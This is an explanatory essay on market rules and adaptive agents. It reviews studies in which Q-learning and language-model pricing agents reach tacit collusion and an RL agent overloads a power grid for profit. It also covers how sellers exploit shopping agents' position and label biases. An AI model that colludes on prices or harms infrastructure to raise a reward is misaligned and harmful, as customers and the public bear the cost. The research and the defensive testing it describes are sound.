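When competing sellers all use learning programs, each program is part of the environment the others learn from. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. Each chose from 15 prices, remembered only the prices from the previous round, and learned from its own profits. On a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit, the programs reached 70 to 90 per cent.

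Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each would lose by undercutting. The programs had learned such a strategy. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Two checks support this explanation. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish a price cut, made only modest extra profits. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also gained much less, 16 per cent on the same scale at one setting.

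The programs learned very slowly. With typical settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is more than a year and a half at one price change per minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment on real customers for that long.

Critics also doubt that high prices in such simulations always reflect a strategy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this debate. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs may keep prices high only because they haven't explored enough to learn that undercutting pays. Asker and colleagues found that the result depends on the algorithm's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

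This objection doesn't explain everything that Calvano and colleagues found. In the setting they examined most closely, each program was responding as well as possible to the other in about half of the sessions, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2 per cent of their potential payoff. But the objection does mean that a high price alone is poor evidence of collusion. The market's rules also affect whether prices stay high. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, simulated public contracts that go to the lowest bidder, and found that learning agents usually failed to keep bids high. Their agents could choose only between a fair bid and an inflated one.

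### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. These agents could not communicate, unlike the vending-machine operators that agreed prices by email. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

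Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

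Fish and colleagues also examined why the agents avoided price cuts. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and most of these were about avoiding one. That is too few to establish much, so the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but the test doesn't show how much of the original effect it explains. An August 2026 update to the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

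Real competitors may use models from different companies, and Lee tested whether this prevents collusion. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to reason as little as possible. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers' profits were 79 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, Gemini sellers' 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers' 24 per cent. GPT sellers gained nothing, but customers did not benefit either, because GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

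Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started and settled at the highest price. Mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller per model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

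Gemini, the model that raised prices, earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A competitor that noticed this kind of tolerance in a pricing agent could exploit it as it would a market rule, by undercutting the agent slightly and expecting no punishment.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but that a larger and a smaller model can reinforce it, with the larger one setting a high price and the smaller one following. When the agents were told not to collude, prices fell almost to cost, leaving the sellers little profit. By contrast, Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices, found that a ban in the instructions did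 not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. The two results may differ because of the market, the models or the wording, so a regulator would need to test an instruction on the system in question before relying on it.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern fits collusion better than the simpler explanation that the software helps each station find a more profitable price. However, stations choose when to adopt software, and researchers can't tell from prices alone whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

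### When the shopping agent is the rule

A shopping agent decides which seller gets paid, so to a seller it is an incentive rule. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how three models chose among eight products in a mock online shop. They randomized the products' positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels, so differences in product quality could not explain any effect of position or label.

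All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but the favoured column varied. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude or GPT-4.1, but an increase of only 17 per cent with Gemini.

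The table shows how other changes affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Some of this is rational, because a high position or an endorsement on a real site may indicate quality, and people respond to both. An agent that relies on these signals is vulnerable when the platform sells them or awards them for reasons unrelated to the shopper.

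Sellers can also tailor a product's description to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one seller's description without inventing features. Sales did not change significantly in three-quarters of the cases, but the gains in the rest could be large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover. The seller needs only one rewrite and some sales data, so the search takes very little effort.

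Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, so shoppers can't easily protect themselves with instructions. Position also still mattered when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. But an exploit tuned to one model may not last. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. All three models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones made fewer mistakes in the simplest tests, such as finding the cheapest of several identical products. The exact sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to current agents.

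### Platforms and sellers that learn together

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated what could happen if platforms and sellers both learned to use such biases. The platform decided how much sellers' payments counted in its rankings, which products received endorsements, and whether to show decoys that made another product look better. Six sellers decided how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions. All of them used Q-learning and could not communicate. Affonso measured harm using consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

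When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0 per cent compared with a market that ranked products by quality. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 per cent. Better products had higher profit margins, so their sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, and the agent chose good products more often. When both learned, surplus fell by 37.1 per cent, more than twice the 17.4 per cent fall obtained by adding the separate effects. The platform had put paying sellers in the positions the agent favoured, where tailored descriptions were most effective.

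Affonso concludes that the platform acts as a switch that determines whether sellers' learning helps or harms consumers. In the simulation, this learning helped consumers when rankings were based at least one-third on quality, but reduced consumer surplus by 69.2 per cent when rankings were based entirely on payment. The simulation tested no setting between two-thirds payment and full payment, so the harm might set in gradually within that range.

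The shopper in the simulation was a formula, not a language model. Affonso based its biases partly on the tests by Allouah and colleagues, so those biases may be out of date. The formula always bought one of the six products, however bad the selection, and never learned from a poor purchase. Real customers can switch to another shop or another agent, which gives a platform some reason to keep its rankings useful. The simulation is good evidence that platforms and sellers can together harm shoppers without an agreement, but the 37.1 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real marketplace.

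### Agents of unequal ability

A shopper can also lose out because the other side has a more capable agent. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on delegated trading, stronger models got better deals. They may have exploited weaknesses in their counterparts, or they may just have been better at judging what an item is worth or when to walk away. Either way, the weaker agent's customer loses money and may never learn what a stronger agent would have obtained. Market rules can make this gap matter less. In open bargaining, the owner's result depends on the agent's skill, but in a single second-price auction, an agent that can only bid its owner's true value does as well as any other agent could in its place.

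## Can a rule be designed that leaves nothing to exploit?

In a single second-price auction, no agent can do better than bidding what the item is worth to it. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest competing bid.

| Highest other bid | Second price, bids $80 | Second price, bids $100 | Second price, bids $130 | First price, bids $80 | First price, bids $100 | First price, bids $130 |
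|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $20 | $0 | −$30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | −$30 |
| $120 | $0 | $0 | −$20 | $0 | $0 | −$30 |

Under the second-price rule, a bidder who values a painting at $100 can't do better than bidding $100. Bidding less doesn't lower the price she pays, because that price is someone else's bid, and she might lose a painting she could have bought for $90. Bidding more changes the result only when it makes her pay more than the painting is worth to her. Even knowing the other bids in advance wouldn't help her, so an agent has nothing to search for.

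Under the first-price rule, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing. Her best bid is just above the highest other bid. If she values the item at $100 and knows that the highest other bid is $60, she can bid $60.01 and gain $39.99. Bidders therefore have a reason to predict or monitor their rivals' bids, as bidding programs did in Overture's auction.

The formal definition of strategy-proofness extends the idea to any mechanism f that turns reports into an outcome. It requires that

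u(f(v, m), v) ≥ u(f(v′, m), v)

for every participant. Here v stands for the participant's true preferences, v′ for any other report and m for what the others report, while u(x, v) is the value of outcome x to someone with preferences v. The inequality has to hold for every possible m, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the others being honest or competent.

Strategy-proofness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, but harder to combine with a good outcome. An auctioneer could ignore the bids and give a painting to a random bidder. Nobody would gain by lying, but the painting would often go to someone who cares little for it.

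### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes it unnecessary for a designer to search through most other formats, such as those with several rounds, entry fees or rising prices. Suppose two bidders each have a value between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and both know this. In a first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half her value. The auctioneer can instead ask the bidders to report their values, halve the reports, and use the results as bids in a first-price auction. The bidders then have no reason to understate their values, because the auctioneer already halves them.

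The same construction works for any rules and any equilibrium. Participants report their private information to the new mechanism, which carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. A truthful mechanism can therefore achieve whatever a complicated one achieves in equilibrium. Proving that no truthful mechanism can achieve a result also proves that no other mechanism can.

If each participant's original strategy was best whatever the others did, the new mechanism is strategy-proof. The halving auction has a weaker guarantee, because honesty is best only if the other bidder is honest too and both have the beliefs the designer assumed.

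### Rules that survive wrong beliefs

Suppose a bidder in the halving auction values the item at $80. If she reports this, the mechanism bids $40 for her. But she has learned from past auctions that her rival's value never exceeds $50, so the rival's halved bid never exceeds $25. By reporting $50, she wins every time at $25 and gains $55 instead of $40. The designer made honest reporting optimal for a bidder with certain beliefs, but adaptive agents are likely to have different ones because they learn from data the designer may never see.

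In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised his field for assuming too much common knowledge, such as what each trader believes about the others' preferences, and argued that useful theory would have to depend on less of it. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, examined what follows if a rule must work whatever its participants believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs.

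Bergemann and Morris compared two requirements. Under the first, each participant expects to do best by being honest, whatever her beliefs. Under the second, honesty is best for each participant whatever the others' private information is, as long as they report it honestly. If each person's value depends only on her own information, the second requirement is the same as strategy-proofness. Bergemann and Morris proved that the two requirements are equivalent when the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of preferences, and also when participants value money in the standard additive way and the designer can set payments freely. In these settings, a designer who doesn't want to rely on beliefs must meet the second requirement.

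The equivalence does not hold in general, and it fails in some cases where the payments must add up to zero. If the designer would accept several different outcomes, a rule can make the choice among them depend on participants' beliefs. Such a rule may work for all beliefs without meeting the second requirement.

A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium can still have other equilibria. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder and $90 to another. In a second-price auction, the first could bid $1,000 and the second nothing. Neither would gain by changing her bid, and the seller would receive nothing. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) studies when a rule can exclude such outcomes whatever participants believe about each other. One condition is that honesty must be strictly better than lying. A second-price auction doesn't satisfy it, since a bidder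 who is going to lose gets nothing either way. Switching formats at random, the partial remedy for learning agents described earlier, helps because it gives likely losers a reason to bid honestly.

### What no rule can achieve

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings, without using chance or payments, when at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. The only such rule that is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

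For example, suppose seven people vote and the option with the most votes wins, with ties settled alphabetically. Three vote for A, three for B, and one for C, so A wins. If the voter who chose C prefers B to A, she can vote for B and get her second choice instead of her third. The theorem implies that every other rule except dictatorship also rewards dishonesty in some situation.

The theorem doesn't apply if a designer gives up one of its assumptions. With only two options, a majority vote is strategy-proof. Auctions avoid the theorem because they use payments and their designers can assume that everyone prefers to pay less. A designer can also use what is known about voters' preferences. Suppose three drivers vote on a minimum fare. Their ideal fares are $6, $8 and $13, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her ideal. If the platform picks the middle vote, $8, the driver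 who wants $13 can't raise the result by voting for $50. Voting for less than $8 would move it further from her ideal.

Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar limit on trade between two people in 1983. A seller has one item, a buyer may want it, and each knows only what it is worth to them. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade makes sense. Both people care only about their average gain. The theorem states that no mechanism can meet all of these conditions:

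- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
- No outside money is needed.
- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.

By the revelation principle, this result also rules out every kind of haggling. It excludes even rules that make honesty optimal only for people with the right beliefs.

The table shows the cost when both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The averages include pairs that don't trade.

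| Rule | When the two trade | Average gain from trade | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays the seller's value, seller receives the buyer's value | Buyer's value is higher | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Buyer's value is at least $25 higher | $14.06 | $0 |
| Fixed price of $50 | Buyer's value is above $50, seller's is below | $12.50 | $0 |

The first and third rules are strategy-proof, meaning no one can gain by misreporting, but the second relies on correct beliefs. A platform that wants strategy-proofness without a subsidy can use the fixed price, which achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, so the loss is fairly modest.

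### Nearly unexploitable in a large market

When a market has many buyers and sellers, each person's report has little effect on the price. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish used this to define a weaker goal, called strategy-proofness in the large. Suppose the other participants' reports are independent random draws from the same distribution, which gives every possible report some chance of appearing. A mechanism meets the goal if, for any such distribution, the most a participant can expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

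Consider an auction of identical items in which every winner pays the highest losing bid. One bidder wants two items and values each at $10. In a small market, two items are for sale and the only other bidder offers $6 for one. In a large market, 1,000 items are for sale, the highest losing bid is $6 and nearby bids are a cent apart.

| Market and payment rule | Gain from honest bids | Best dishonest alternative | Gain from that |
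|---|---|---|---|
| Small, highest losing bid | $8.00 | Bid for only one item, so that nobody loses and the price is zero | $10.00 |
| Large, highest losing bid | $8.00 | Bid for only one item, which lowers the price to $5.99 | $4.01 |
| Large, winners pay their own bids | $0.00 | Bid just above the lowest winning bid, about $6 | About $8.00 |

In a large market, bidders have no reason to lie under the first payment rule, but they still do under the second, because a winner's own bid sets what she pays. For the same reason, adding more advertisers would not have fixed Overture's original auction. Azevedo and Budish showed that, under some technical conditions, if a rule achieves an outcome through an equilibrium that depends on beliefs, another rule that is strategy-proof in the large can achieve nearly the same outcome in a large market. A designer of a large market therefore gives up little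 by requiring rules to be strategy-proof in the large.

Adaptive agents may not fit this model well. Many copies of one language model might submit similar reports, so the reports would not be independent. An agent that buys for 100,000 users is not a small participant, even if each user is. Small gains can also add up. If lying earns half a cent per order, an agent that places a million orders makes an extra $5,000.

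### One bidder with two names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several different items. Bidders report what each combination of items is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner then pays the amount by which her presence hurts the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without her minus the value they get with her there. With a single item, this equals the second-highest bid. If every bidder has only one identity, the auction is strategy-proof and puts the items where they are worth most.

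Suppose one bidder values items A and B together at $8, a rival values the pair at $7, and neither wants just one of the items. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays $7. But the rival can open a second account and bid $8 for A from one account and $8 for B from the other. The separate bids total $16, against $8 for the pair, so each account wins its item.

To set the first account's price, the auctioneer works out what the others could have had without it. That is at most $8, either from the honest bidder taking the pair or from the second account taking B. With the first account present, the others still get $8 because the second account gets B, so the first account pays nothing. By the same reasoning, neither does the second. Each account's bid alone matches the honest bidder's offer, so the other account appears to take nothing from the other bidders. The rival gets a pair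 it values at $7 for free, the seller loses $7 in revenue, and the pair goes to the bidder who values it less.

The trick can lose money. If two more bidders each offered $5 for one of the items, the accounts would pay $5 apiece and the rival would lose $3. An agent would have to learn from earlier auctions when the trick is safe.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002) that changing the payment formula can't fix this. If bidders can use several names and can value combinations of items in any way, no auction can always choose the most valuable allocation and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. Their proof uses three situations, shown here with specific numbers. In each, a competitor offers $12 for the pair.

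1. Ann wants only A and Ben wants only B, each at $7. They should win, because $14 beats $12. Ann would still win if she valued A at $5.01, and the auction couldn't then charge her more than that. It can't charge her more at $7 either, or she would say $5.01. The same goes for Ben.
2. Cara values each item at $7 and wants both. She could pose as Ann and Ben and pay at most $10.02. To stop her from gaining by this, the auction must charge her no more than $10.02 when she bids honestly.
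3. Dan values each item at $5.90, or $11.80 for both, so he should lose. But if he claims to value them as Cara does, he wins the pair for at most $10.02 and gains at least $1.78.

The auction therefore has to reward one lie or the other, or sometimes choose a less valuable allocation. Selling the pair only as a bundle in a second-price auction would remove the reason for a second account, but Ann and Ben would lose to the competitor's $12 bid.

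Yokoo and colleagues also identified settings in which the VCG auction is safe from false names, such as when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. False names become a danger when items are worth more together than separately. A platform that sells single products is therefore less exposed to them than one that sells connecting flights or blocks of advertising time.

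### What the guarantees take for granted

The proof that the VCG auction is strategy-proof assumes that every account is a separate person, so exploits that use false identities don't contradict it. Most of the other guarantees depend on similar conditions.

| Assumption | How a participant can break it | What an adaptive agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one fixed identity | Split a bid between two accounts | Can run many accounts with little labour |
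| The list of actions is complete | Log off to start a surge, which a flat surge bonus doesn't prevent | Can try unusual sequences of permitted actions |
| There are no side deals | Pay a rival to stay away | Can negotiate with many other agents at once |
| There are no later rounds | Refuse a good price to get a lower one next time | Can remember past rounds and wait patiently |

Strategy-proofness also only prevents people from gaining by lying alone, so it offers no protection against groups that collude. If the painting is worth $100 to one bidder and $90 to another, the first can pay the second $20 to stay away. She then pays the seller nothing and gains $80 instead of $10, while the seller loses $90.

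People could do all of this before adaptive agents existed, but agents make it much cheaper.

A platform can enforce the assumption about identities fairly directly, by checking documents or requiring a deposit for each account. Eliminating later rounds is much harder, because most platforms want their customers to return. A shop could at least stop using a customer's own refusals to set her next price. Even then, owners may gain by misinforming their own agents if the rival's agent learns from one auction to the next.

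The assumption about actions is the hardest to check, because nobody can confirm that a list contains everything a participant might do. This assumption also limits the revelation principle. Yokoo and colleagues point out that when people can use several accounts, the set of accounts they control is part of their private information. In general, a truthful mechanism would then have to ask them how many they control.

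### Taking the speed out of trading

Designers can sometimes remove the feature that makes an exploit profitable without making the whole mechanism strategy-proof. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. This rule can reward a trader for being a microsecond faster than everyone else.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured what that speed is worth using a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their prices are almost perfectly correlated over a minute but almost uncorrelated over a millisecond. When one price jumps, the other is briefly out of date, and a fast trader can buy at the old price before the market maker withdraws the offer. There were about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year for this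 pair alone.

Between 2005 and 2011, competition on speed cut the median duration of these opportunities from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the median profit per unit barely changed. A new cable between New York and Chicago, which cost an estimated $300 million, shortened the round trip for messages from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon made it obsolete. Market makers pass on their losses from this competition to ordinary investors by charging a wider spread.

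Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short time, such as a second (a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015), and then executes trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. If the interval lasts τ and one trader is faster than the rest by δ, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last δ of the interval, so its value falls to δ/τ of what it was. With one auction per second, a one-millisecond lead is worth a thousandth as much as before.

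Batching also makes fast traders compete on price. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100.00 to $100.05 while an old offer to sell at $100.01 is still open. In continuous trading, the first buyer gains four cents. In a batch auction, everyone who has seen the news can bid for the share, which pushes the price up to about $100.05 and leaves almost no profit.

This makes the speed race unprofitable without anyone having to detect or punish fast traders. But it would not stop every exploit. For example, if the exchange published unfilled orders after each auction, a trader could still mislead others with orders she planned to cancel before the next one.

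The main objection to batching is that it might make trading worse for investors. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) cites the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. After the switch, the number of shares on offer more than doubled, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading, but the switch is a reasonable test case.

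However, effective spreads, which measure what traders actually pay relative to the midpoint of the quoted prices, rose sharply on the day of the switch and stayed higher. The pandemic was also disrupting markets at the time, so neither change has a clear cause. Taiwan's auctions ran every five seconds, while the 2015 proposal called for one every tenth of a second. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether much faster auctions would help or hurt investors.

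### Do language models report honestly when honesty pays?

A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie, but participants who don't understand it may lie anyway, and people often do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether language models are more reliable, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five agents ranked five places at companies, high schools or nurseries, and a mechanism assigned the places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. An agent counted as honest only if it submitted its true ranking in full.

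| Mechanism | How it assigns places | Strategy-proof? | Honest people | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Schools hold their best applicant provisionally while the others apply elsewhere | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities at different schools | Yes | 56–96% | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
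| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Runs deferred acceptance again without applications that blocked others and then failed | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Boston mechanism | Schools accept applicants immediately and finally | No | Many misreport | Lowest of the five |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. The comparison with the models is most reliable for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the preferences and instructions from one of those experiments. The models were more honest under the strategy-proof version, whereas people were more honest under the other.

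The models had more trouble with complicated rules. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but Gemini was less honest under it than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't. GPT was more honest under top trading cycles. The models' lies also succeeded more often when the rules were simple. Agents that misreported often got a better place under the Boston mechanism, but lying under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance often left them worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately. Agents were also less honest when competing for jobs than for school or nursery places, although the rules were the same.

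These mechanisms differ in more than complexity. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) isolated the effect of presentation by keeping the allocation and payment rule the same. It compared sealed bids with a rising price in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. In the rising-price format, each agent only had to say at every step whether it would stay in. An agent that leaves when the price reaches its value gets the same result as one that bids its value in a sealed auction.

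Economists call the rising-price version obviously strategy-proof because, at any point where an agent might abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. For example, suppose a bidder is deciding whether to stay while the price is below her value. If she stays and later leaves at her value, she can't lose money, and if she leaves now, she gets nothing, so she doesn't have to consider what the others might do.

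| Average bid minus true value | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | −$0.50 | −$1.60 | −$3.30 | −$5.30 |
| Rising price | −$0.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.50 | −$0.30 |

With sealed bids, the most common plan was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin". That makes sense in a first-price auction but gains nothing here. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones were already close to bidding honestly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* also found a large difference between models. In that 2026 test, Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 auctions, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once.

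The models may be honest partly because they have already read about the mechanisms. In the matching tests, agents sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy, although their instructions mentioned neither. A platform that invents its own rule can't rely on this, because the models won't have read about it. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of a rule's properties for models to find.

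A short explanation in the instructions can reduce agents' errors. Zhu and colleagues told some agents in deferred acceptance that a rejection only redirects an application and never eliminates it. The share of school pairs that agents ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. In the sealed-bid auction, they told agents that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, and the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. The auction result is less certain, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance after correcting for all 20 variations tested. Asking agents to think about their opponents made their bids worse.

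The explanation must describe the rule accurately. In a first-price auction, an agent that believed its bid didn't affect the price would bid its full value and gain nothing.

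## Can a platform find and close the exploits first?

A platform that can't prove its rules are safe can try to exploit them before anyone else does. It builds a simulator of the market, including the software that applies the rules, and trains an agent in it with profit as the only reward. Staff inspect the strategies that earned the most, change any rules they exploit, and train the agent again.

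In the simulator, an agent at the shop that lets customers keep a bonus on cancelled orders can place orders, apply codes, cancel, return goods and open accounts. If an honest customer ends the month $20 ahead and the agent ends it $900 ahead, staff read through the agent's orders to find out why. A person has to do this because the profit might come from shrewd buying that the shop is happy to reward. If they find an exploit, the new rule has to remove the reason it was profitable, not just block the agent's latest sequence of actions.

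### Two early tests on electricity markets

*Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010) tested a rule that California had proposed to stop power plants from overcharging when the grid could not do without them. The simulator used 184 days of demand data from 2004 and had 23 plants that used Q-learning to choose how far above their costs to bid, up to 16 per cent.

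Without the rule, buyers paid 9.7 per cent more than they would have if every plant had bid its costs, and the largest plant's profit was 47.9 per cent higher. Two plants with 64 per cent of the capacity in one area learned to bid high on the same busy days, although neither could see the other's past bids.

Under the proposed rule, the grid operator first works out how much each plant would produce if it ignored the bottlenecks where plants face little competition. It then repeats the calculation with every bottleneck included. A plant that has to produce more the second time could set its own price, so the operator cuts its bid to cost plus 10 per cent. With this rule, buyers paid only 2 per cent more than in the benchmark, and the largest plant no longer gained from bidding above its costs.

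The test covered only one way of exploiting the market. Yu and colleagues assumed that plants would not hold back capacity, and each agent could only raise its whole cost curve by a percentage. The agents therefore could not have found the combination of high and negative bids that JPMorgan began using in California seven months after the paper appeared.

In a simulation published in 2021, an agent had a less obvious way to make money. A local grid operator paid generators for reactive power, which helps keep the voltage within safe limits. The agent owned nine generators but could not change their bids. It could, however, shift the consumption of nine electricity users in the same area by an hour or two. Its reward was the generators' income, minus a penalty for giving impossible instructions.

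The agent learned to make its nine users draw full power at the same time, which lowered the voltage and overloaded nearby lines. The operator's software had to correct the voltage, but the overloaded lines kept it from using distant generators, so it bought from the agent's own generators. Fifteen separately trained agents averaged more than four times the normal profit. In twelve weeks of test data, they caused about 2,200 line overloads on average, compared with three when the users behaved normally.

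The researchers had tripled all electricity use in the model, which made the grid much easier to overload, and the operator had no other way to correct the voltage, so the figures are a poor guide to real grids. But the agent found the strategy without any hint that causing trouble would be profitable. The result also pointed to a specific fault in the operator's software, which treated the safety limits as absolute and would pay any price to meet them.

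Engineers call a related exploit increase-decrease gaming. For example, a company that could charge electric cars at any time overnight books the evening peak because it expects the grid operator to pay it to move. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) models an operator that plans for this. A contract lets the operator reduce the company's connection in up to 15 per cent of the hours in a year, and the operator chooses those hours after working out how the company would respond to each choice.

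In the case study, such contracts could, for example, cut the operator's costs by 25 per cent with little effect on the company's profit. How well the contracts worked depended heavily on whether the operator anticipated the gaming. The model assumes that both sides know each other's aims and constraints, so a real operator would probably save less.

### Measuring how easy a rule is to manipulate

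Tests can also compare how easily different rules can be exploited. Voting is a good subject because under almost every voting rule, voters can gain in some situations by lying about their preferences. The rules can therefore be compared by how easily a voter can find a lie that works.

With four candidates, the Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for last. Suppose three voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D and a fourth ranks them A, B, C, D. The fifth voter also prefers A, then B.

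| Fifth voter's ballot | A's points | B's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | 12 | 13 | B |
| A, C, D, B | 12 | 11 | A |

She gets her favourite by ranking B last. Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until someone has a majority. She could not change the result under that rule, because B already has three of the five first places.

She also had to know that the race was between A and B. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) measured how well neural networks manipulate elections without seeing the other ballots. The researchers trained over 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and a summary of all voters' preferences, such as which candidate would win each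 head-to-head contest. They then measured the voter's average gain as a share of the difference in value between her best and worst candidates.

Borda was easy to manipulate even with limited information. Instant runoff was much more resistant, although a voter who knew every ballot could have manipulated it quite profitably. Its resistance therefore depends partly on secrecy, and a platform would weaken it by publishing ballots before voting closed. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect any candidate who beats every other one head to head, were the least manipulable rules overall.

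Computational hardness did not reliably prevent manipulation. Finding a successful lie under the Nanson voting rule is computationally hard in the worst case when there are many candidates, but neural networks still learned to profit from lying in two of the three models of voters' preferences. Holliday and colleagues tested only one manipulator at a time, so the results don't show what happens when several voters use such networks.

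A voter can rank four candidates in only 24 ways, so a program can try every ballot and find out whether any lie would help. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to design a test that distinguishes a language model that missed an opportunity from one that had none. The paper does not yet report how any language model performs.

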